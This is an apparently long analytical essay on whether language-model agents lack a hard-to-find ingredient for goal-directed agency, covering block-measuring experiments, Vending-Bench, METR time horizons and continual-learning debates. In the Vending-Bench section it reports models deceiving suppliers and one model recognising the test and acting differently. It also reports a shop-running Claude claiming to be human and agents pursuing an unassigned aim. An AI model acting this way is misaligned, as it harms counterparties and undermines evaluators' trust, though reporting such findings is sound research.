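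The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. One measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of nine by about a third of that. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block. They then used its errors to simulate how well it would build towers if it measured just as carefully when building. Other tasks tested planning, carrying out a plan despite random disturbances, and all of these together.

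None of the eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic appeared fully goal-directed on the two-block task. All took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger job than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. A prompt telling the model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

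Goal-directedness was also distinct from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to instructions, yet did no better than the others when it had to plan the tower first. The models ranked roughly the same on goal-directedness across tasks, which suggests it may be a stable property of each model. This supports the idea that persistence is separate from competence. It doesn't suggest that persistence is especially hard to add, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to the maximum score that the shortfall could have been chance.

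Everitt and colleagues left out most reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore provide little evidence about the kind of training that is supposed to teach persistence, although they include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The researchers also tested only goals stated in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring for that reason.

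Later work has begun to look inside the models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents in altered environments and with several goals at once, and also probes the model's internal representations. This combination should help distinguish an agent that keeps track of a goal from one whose habits happen to suit the usual environment.

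*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* suggests that persistence and competence are less separate than the block experiments imply. It gives models simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, on the expectation that these underlie success at long tasks. Models' scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on a benchmark of real software bugs. The results are preliminary, and a general improvement in the models could have raised both scores. Still, if adaptability required something language models lack, we would not expect it to track their ordinary progress in coding so closely.

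### Coherent and scattered failures

A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way. Hägele and colleagues used this to study much more capable models than their toy networks. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. They called the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". An archer who always hits 3 cm to the left of the target has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so the incoherence is 0. An archer who hits 3 cm to the left half the time and 3 cm to the right the other half has the same squared error, but the average shot is on target, so all of the error is variance and the incoherence is 1.

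The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, general knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more scattered their failures were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, longer attempts were more scattered than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models had more consistent failures on easy questions and tended to have more scattered ones on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy.

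Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations add up over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo its actions and start again. Hägele and colleagues argue that nobody should expect AI systems to act as optimisers "without considerable effort", and that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

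That is good evidence against the idea that coherent agency emerges just from making models larger. It is weaker evidence on whether developers can train models to have it. Incoherence is measured as a share of the error, so it can rise while the error falls. An agent that used to fail at half its tasks and now fails at 2% of them has become far better at achieving goals, even if its remaining failures follow no pattern. The tests also had clear right answers, and the researchers expect most errors to be consistent where training rewards the wrong thing.

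### A simulated year in business

Business simulations come closer to the long projects that premise 4 is about. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a vending machine, a long job made up of easy steps. Their performance often deteriorated over a long run. The paper cites a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that long-term coherence might be what AI still lacked to become a "digital co-worker".

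Their company, Andon Labs, also made a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers cheat, some deliveries never arrive and some customers demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, a run covers many millions of tokens. The score is the model's final balance.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The designers estimate that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what the best model earned. Still, these models turned $500 into many times that amount over the course of a year, despite setbacks, which is a clear case of steering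 towards an outcome.

The three models that Andon Labs tested that month all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The models seem to have chosen these actions for their results, although they could also have picked them up from human accounts of dishonest dealing. A final balance can't show which explanation is right. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending simulation, similarly criticizes judging agents only by their final results, and scores separate parts of the operation at individual sites.

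A better model doesn't always make more money. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in the vending-machine test, although it led several general rankings in November 2026. Fable recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale prices. In the terms of the block experiments, it had abilities it didn't fully use. Its caution also makes the score a doubtful measure of how it would run a business it believed to be real.

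Models have done worse so far at running real businesses. Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own real-world businesses and compete to make a profit. Early on, a business called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and another called Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503.

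New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures don't prove much yet, but this is the kind of test needed to assess Byrnes's view. If later models keep earning more in simulations while real businesses like these still fail without human help, that will be good evidence that something is missing. If the real businesses also start to make money after only more of the usual training, it will be hard to argue that whatever was missing was difficult to develop.

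## From AutoGPT to autonomous coding agents, 2023 to 2026

An easy way to test premise 4 is to put a language model in a loop with tools and give it a long task. If the model lacks a separate and difficult ingredient, the agent should keep failing at long tasks even as developers improve the model in their usual ways. Many programmers began running this test in spring 2023.

### The AutoGPT loop

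Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was a scaffold that called GPT-4 repeatedly without waiting for a person to write the next prompt. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. In the included sample, the agent's role was to develop and run businesses, and its first goal was to increase its net worth. This is close to the test that Byrnes later proposed.

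1. AutoGPT sent GPT-4 a prompt containing the role, the goals, a list of commands, the most recent steps and some older notes that seemed relevant. The commands included searching the web, reading a page, writing a file, running a program and handing a simple task to a helper agent, which ran on the older GPT-3.5 by default.
2. GPT-4 replied in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command.
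3. AutoGPT carried out the command, after asking the user for permission unless the user had turned this off.
4. It added the result to the history and saved a copy in a searchable memory.
5. It went back to the first step, until GPT-4 gave the command for "finished" or the user stopped it.

AutoGPT met the loop criterion of agency at release. Within weeks it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it rarely finished anything longer than simple web research.

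Suppose AutoGPT's goal was to compare five pairs of headphones and save the result in a file. If GPT-4 misread a price, the wrong price went into the notes and every later step relied on it. GPT-4 also wrote a new plan at each step, so a side problem, such as missing software, could gradually replace the comparison as the focus. GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so AutoGPT had to leave out older steps. If that included the record of a search, GPT-4 often requested the same search again, got the same result and ended up in a loop.

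Yann LeCun was making a general version of this argument in talks that spring. If each token has a fixed probability e of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign. By the same formula, an agent with a 5% chance of error at each step would have a less than even chance of success after 14 steps.

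The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the effective error rate is 0.5%, and it can take about 138 steps before its chance of success falls to one half. A moderate improvement at catching errors can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times longer. AutoGPT did ask GPT-4 to criticise its own plan at every step, but this didn't ensure that the criticism was accurate.

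Han Xiao, who ran the search company Jina AI, estimated that a 50-step AutoGPT task cost $14.40 in OpenAI fees. He thought this made AutoGPT impractical for most businesses, particularly as it kept getting stuck in loops. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, thought that agents built around language models were a likely route to general AI and that their early failures were weak evidence about later versions. In August 2023, ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, reported that agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks relevant to surviving and spreading without human help. This result was consistent with both the view that language models were the wrong basis for agents and the view that GPT-4 was just too unreliable.

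### Bug fixing and the first commercial agents

SWE-bench, a test that researchers at Princeton and Chicago published in October 2023, made it possible to track later progress. It consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to change the code so that it passes the tests that accompanied the real fix. At launch the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. It was given a selection of files and wrote its change in one go, rather than working as an agent.

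The first big improvement came from the scaffold. In April 2024 a Princeton group released SWE-agent, which gave GPT-4 Turbo simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files and showed it the results. This raised the model's score on SWE-bench from 1.3% to 12.5% without changing its weights. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition had announced Devin, which it marketed as the first AI software engineer and which scored 13.9% on a quarter of the problems. Cognition didn't say which model Devin used, but SWE-agent's similar score suggests that much of Devin's performance came from its scaffold.

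Devin did less well with customers. The research lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks over about a month. It completed three and failed 14, and the results of the other three were unclear. In one case it spent more than a day trying to use a feature that the hosting service didn't have, behaviour similar to AutoGPT's.

From the summer of 2024, the scaffold mattered less. A system called Agentless did as well as the open-source agents of the time on a smaller set of SWE-bench problems, although it took the model through fixed steps instead of letting it choose what to do next. In August, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness, and most developers switched to it.

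| Release | Model | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 22% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | 49% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 75% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% |

Anthropic measured the first three models with the same scaffold, which had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, so the rise from 22% to 49% came from the models. According to Kaplan's figures, the three Sonnet models in the table had nearly the same pretraining loss, so most of the rise from 33% to 62% must have come from post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, and their best reported scores were about 33% and 69%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the most likely main cause, since it suits programs that have to pass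 tests.

By the middle of 2025 the scaffold could be very simple. The SWE-agent group wrote a version of about 100 lines that only let a model run commands. It solved about 22% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with GPT-4o and about 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, which was released in May 2025.

SWE-bench became less informative as scores rose. Its problems come from public projects, so a model may have seen the real fixes in pretraining. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in early 2026, partly for this reason and partly because many of the problems models still failed had faulty tests. Progress was also slower than some people had forecast. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the *AI 2027* scenario required a score of 85% by the end of that month, when the best was 75%.

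### Computer use and the products of 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate an ordinary computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It succeeded at 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test using everyday programs, compared with about 72% for people. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill had spread to other software surprisingly quickly. This is some of the better evidence for the thin-layer account, because narrow extra training produced a broad skill, although the skill was poor at first. OpenAI's rival system reached 38% in January 2025 after reinforcement learning, and in March 2026 GPT-5.4 reached 75% on a revised version of the test, slightly above the human figure.

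Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025, works inside a programmer's project. It reads and edits files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. OpenAI followed with Codex that spring, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. All three use roughly the same loop as AutoGPT, but they have better tools and can work with far more text at once.

The models had changed more than the loop around them. OpenAI trained the first Codex model, a version of o3, with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks in which it could run tests until they passed. This gave it practice at recovering from its own errors, which AutoGPT had most needed.

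### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon measures progress in a unit that doesn't depend on one set of bug reports. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method starts with over a hundred tasks that can be scored automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do them, usually under the same conditions as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks* explains that people could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours.

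Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and H is the time horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

When the task length t equals the horizon H, the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of k, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. tdo reports that GPT-5 has a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes, which makes k about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 36% chance on tasks twice as long as its horizon and about 26% on tasks of eight hours.

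A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean agents can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the people METR timed were new to each task, and an experienced employee would often have been quicker.

The results can also be used to check LeCun's formula. If GPT-5 had the same risk of making an irreparable error in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, rather than the reported 25. It would also have roughly even odds on every task of about two hours. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Compounding errors therefore can't be the whole explanation, and success must also depend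 on whether the model has what a particular task requires.

### The series from 2023 to 2026

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

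METR made these estimates with different versions of its test. After it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, its estimate of o3's horizon, for example, rose to nearly two hours.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring a sudden leap, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Companies did scale it up a great deal, and some also trained much larger models than GPT-4, but progress came without any very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the 2026 update, estimates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing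 budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

On this account reinforcement learning made the curve steeper. A missing ingredient that someone had suddenly found would more naturally have produced a step.

The pace has still surprised people who work on these measurements. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to that figure within weeks.

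The estimate for Opus 4.6 is rough, though. METR first put it at over 14 hours, then found a statistical mistake. The corrected figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at a doubling every four months. The estimate is so uncertain because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR often had to guess how long the longer ones would take a person. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

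Two statisticians' checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting the people who failed would raise them by 28% to 47%.

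In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly increases. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress in 2023 and 2024 was in the easier range and later progress was beyond it, so progress may have accelerated in 2025 even though the trend on METR's chart is a straight line.

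METR added tasks to its set in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones and that others are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that require judgement.

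### Learning an unfamiliar game

Time horizons mostly measure skill in fields that developers train for heavily. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, instead puts an AI system into small video games without instructions. The system has to discover the controls and the goal by experiment, and it scores better if it needs fewer actions. People could solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1%.

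Eight months later, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted scaffold therefore added almost 30 percentage points, a partial exception to the decline of scaffolds since 2024. The much larger increase, from under 1% to 70.3%, came from newer models, but no public data show how much of it came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

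This result is awkward for Byrnes, who expects language models to struggle more the further they get from existing human material. Exploring a new game to discover its goal is a fairly pure case of steering. He could reply that companies had eight months to train on similar games. The games are also short, so a model can keep everything it has learned about a game in its working text.

### What agents still get wrong

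Success on tidy tasks overstates how useful agents are at work. In October 2025 Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had done for paying clients, such as animations, building plans and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since, but the problem remains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

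OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real use, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They cover tasks that its researchers hand over to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human intervention:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
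| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones in March, so their horizon in real use more than doubled in seven months. Part of this gain may be due to the researchers, who changed which tasks they handed over and may have become better at choosing them. The average also combines very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

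*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from data like these that METR's chart badly misleads people. Naam compares 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Extending METR's trend with Epoch's index gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google (about 9 minutes).

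The gap is real, but measuring it at an 80% success rate makes it look larger. Some of the tasks people assign are impossible or badly described. If a fifth of them were, even a very capable agent could not succeed much more than 80% of the time on very short tasks, so its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Naam discusses impossible tasks in his replies to critics. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of roughly two hours, which is far below the METR trend but much longer than a few minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is also extrapolated, not measured.

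Agents most clearly lack judgement about work that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress in test design. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at it, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

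One would expect this pattern if most of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The pattern is also consistent with the detour view, because if judgement improves only as fast as developers find ways to score it, agents could remain dependent on people for the most important parts of a long project.

### A gradual rise and a missing ingredient

Language models have met the loop criterion of agency since AutoGPT. Coding agents now also meet the steering criterion, at least in software and for tasks that take a person hours to a day or more, because they recover from failed tests and wrong assumptions that would have stopped AutoGPT. They don't clearly hold goals across tasks. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had together pursued an aim nobody had assigned them. Their aims therefore don't always come from the prompt, but this happened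 within a single evaluation.

The way coding agents improved counts against premise 4. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that language models lacked something agents needed, and in a sense they did, because running GPT-4 in a loop wasn't enough. They lacked reliability and the ability to recover from mistakes, which developers supplied over three years with better scaffolds, larger models and above all more reinforcement learning. That makes the missing ingredient separate from pretraining, as premise 4 says. But it's difficult to call it hard in the sense the detour argument needs, since several companies found it at about the same time and the agents got somewhat better each time developers added more of it.

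A smooth curve can't rule out every missing ingredient. The time horizon is an average over many tasks, and GPT-5's results show that a model can consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others of the same length. A model could also lack an ability without affecting the curve if no task in the set required it.

Byrnes thinks language models lack the ability to keep building on what they learn. He told Liron Shapira that a language model might invent an important new mathematical concept, but couldn't then spend months developing further ideas from it if the concept existed only in its context window and not in its weights. He said the same kind of learning happens when someone packs groceries every day and gradually gets a feel for it. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so a newcomer can do each one without having done the others. An agent could therefore reach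 a time horizon of a week or a month on these tasks without showing that it can use what it learns on one job to do the next.

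## Whether systems trained on human text can learn beyond it

Byrnes's claim that language models can't keep building on what they learn is the most developed argument for premise 2, which holds that competence acquired by imitation doesn't extend far past human examples. In his view, the models lack continual learning, which goes on indefinitely after deployment and lets new knowledge build on earlier new knowledge. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines the term similarly, as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, and describes people as still better at it than AI.

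Byrnes thinks the AI industry often uses the term too narrowly. Developers worry that a model loses track of information, so they give it better notes or a longer context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. He argues that no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what 20 years of work in a field would, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

### The sealed box and the missing linear algebra

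In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual-reality environment for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have made scientific and technological progress comparable to humanity's since 30,000 BC. He thinks such progress is "fundamentally impossible" for language models as we know them.

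A shorter version lasts 100 years and borrows Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes expects human geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He accepts that future models might match what the humans could do in one minute, because people can hardly learn anything new in that time.

Byrnes considers two ways the models might succeed. They could write textbooks on their discoveries and keep them in very long context windows, but he thinks they would fail to understand the textbooks. Or some mechanism could update their weights. That mechanism would have to select which ideas to keep, and if it kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate until the whole system went badly wrong. He concludes that the selection has to depend on results, which is the consequentialism of his either-or argument. After enough centuries, little of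 what the models knew would still come from pretraining.

Results in the box depend on more than the ability to learn. A virtual world follows whatever physics its programmers wrote, so neither people nor models could discover a new particle in it. The comparison is fairest in fields where thought and computation are enough for discovery, most obviously mathematics.

The other thought experiment is about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose a developer trains a language model only on writing from before linear algebra existed, or on modern writing with everything related to or derived from it removed. The developer then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window. Could the model answer tricky questions that the textbooks don't directly answer, and build on the ideas to make further progress?

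Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't. Linear algebra is a set of interrelated concepts, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, and most sentences in a textbook connect one of them to another. A reader who knows none of these concepts can't understand such a sentence. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't help to add the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who developed much of the subject in the 1800s.

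Nobody has run this experiment. It would be far easier than the sealed box, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Linear algebra is used throughout modern physics, statistics and computing, so removing everything derived from it would also remove much of what makes a model good at mathematics. If the model succeeded despite this, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

### Why a frozen model might not be able to copy a learner

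A defender of language models might answer that people learn continually, so a good enough imitator of people would do so too. Byrnes argued against this in 2026 with the example of the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that taught itself to play Atari games. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. In simplified form, it learns by adjusting its weights w after each move:

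w ← w + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] × ∇Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the move earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation s′. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The gradient ∇Q is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that estimate, and α sets the size of the step. Each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the program can't make the millionth adjustment without first making all the earlier ones.

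Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict the deep Q network's moves as the deep Q network improves over a million iterations. The developer freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. If the deep Q network kept running, it might improve for another ten million moves and find strategies it had never used. Byrnes doesn't believe the frozen imitator would improve in this way.

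Byrnes grants that a perfect imitator, able to consider every possible program, would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer can only learn functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. To imitate the deep Q network, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing text. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result is to run the learning algorithm itself, with code that changes the weights, and that this is no longer imitation learning.

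He says the same about people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe changed over that month in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data.

Imitation can copy a very simple learner. One commenter trained a small recurrent network, which carries a state from step to step, to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples were 50 steps long, and the network kept learning correctly up to step 100. But the method only tracks how often it has tried each machine and how much each has paid, while the deep Q network had hundreds of thousands of weights to update.

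Researchers have tried more ambitious versions, in which a transformer learns from the complete learning histories of game-playing agents. Byrnes thinks they confuse learning a teacher's tricks with learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat the boss in a video game, and then beat it on your second try, you have learned how to beat that boss. He suggested ending the training data while the teacher is still improving, to see whether the student improves beyond anything it has seen. A commenter who thought one paper had already shown this later admitted to misreading the graph. The commenter also cited OmniRL, which trains on randomly generated tasks and then adapts to quite different ones, though it doesn't outperform agents trained specifically for them.

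The argument is plausible, but it doesn't quite support premise 2. Another commenter noted that the limitation comes from the transformer's fixed weights, and would be the same if the model had learned by reinforcement instead of imitation. Byrnes agrees, and thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can't teach a frozen model to learn continually either. If so, the origin of the model's competence isn't the obstacle, and the argument about frozen models wouldn't apply to a system that started from human text and kept changing its weights. Byrnes doubts such systems for a separate reason. He doesn't think language models on their own can come up with useful new concepts and train them into their weights.

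### How many new ideas fit into one pass

The discussion under his argument focused on how a transformer processes text. It runs each token through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 100, in a forward pass. When processing the current token, layer 50 can use layer 49's output for earlier tokens, but not layer 80's.

Byrnes argues that this limits how many new ideas a model can build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires some idea of matrix multiplication, which requires some idea of a matrix. If these concepts appeared in pretraining, the model's weights supply their meanings almost at once. If they are all new, the model has to work them out in order through successive layers, and it may run out of layers.

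One commenter replied that written reasoning removes the limit. When a model writes a token and reads it back in, information from the top layer returns to the bottom. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence. Each token returns little information, at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, for a vocabulary of 100,000. But the model can write as many tokens as the problem requires, including notes on where to look the next time a certain problem comes up.

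Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more text in the context window, like an extra chapter of the textbook. On every pass the model processes the textbook and the notes "with fresh eyes", and has only that pass to make sense of them. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes while she writes her notes. If she could send them back to herself before she had learned any linear algebra, her earlier self would still need weeks of study.

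The commenter pointed out that the model doesn't process the text entirely afresh on each pass, because the software stores the activations from earlier tokens and later passes use them. If the model writes a clear explanation of a matrix, the activations stored at the end of it could represent the new concept, and later passes could use them much as they use weights. Byrnes replied that the order of the layers is still a constraint. As another participant explained, the richest representations are in the upper layers, and only even higher layers can read them.

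The commenter accepted this and returned to the written text, suggesting that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations its own early layers can absorb, try several, and detect when one isn't working. By then both sides agreed about the architecture but disagreed about whether a good enough explanation could exist. Byrnes thinks no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never encountered linear algebra.

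Byrnes's prediction may be too strong, because a good explanation can often avoid much of the stack. An eigenvector of a transformation is a direction that it stretches or shrinks without turning, and a model that knew ordinary geometry might understand that sentence easily. Using the idea fluently in a long proof is much harder, and his prediction is more convincing there.

Developers could also change the architecture so that the bottom layer directly reads the top layer's output from the previous token. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its running state could in principle imitate a learner with a billion weights. But he doesn't expect training to find such a solution, or the result to run at a reasonable cost.

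Another reader worried that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out models that can do eight hours of programming in unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that models can do this without learning anything new. A model has been trained on perhaps two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read, day and night. He believes a person who had read that much could do the eight-hour tasks by combining familiar things in new ways.

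If so, recombination can do a lot of valuable work, possibly including AI research. Statistics, machine learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and the commenter who defended written reasoning thinks many improvements to AI need few new ones. Even if Byrnes is right, models that could never found a new science might still automate most of the work of AI research, and that might be enough to find a system that does learn continually.

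### Changing the weights after deployment

Developers can also keep updating a model's weights while it is in use. The simplest approach is to train it on whatever it encounters, but this often damages abilities it already had, and it's frequently unclear which experiences are worth learning from.

Many methods limit the damage by leaving the original weights alone and adding a small correction, called a LoRA adapter. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, the model uses

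W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Ordinarily a developer has to train each adapter. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces the adapter immediately. It has learned to guess roughly where the usual training would have ended up. The language model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window.

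A commenter offered Doc-to-LoRA as evidence that language models are not at an inherent disadvantage to people in continual learning. Byrnes called it a cool idea but not continual learning in his sense. His objection seems right for this version. Doc-to-LoRA moves what a model can get from a document into its weights, and if the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context window, there isn't much understanding to move. A small adapter also has limited room for a new science. Someone else suggested adapters as large as the model itself, which would add room but wouldn't help the model understand the textbook.

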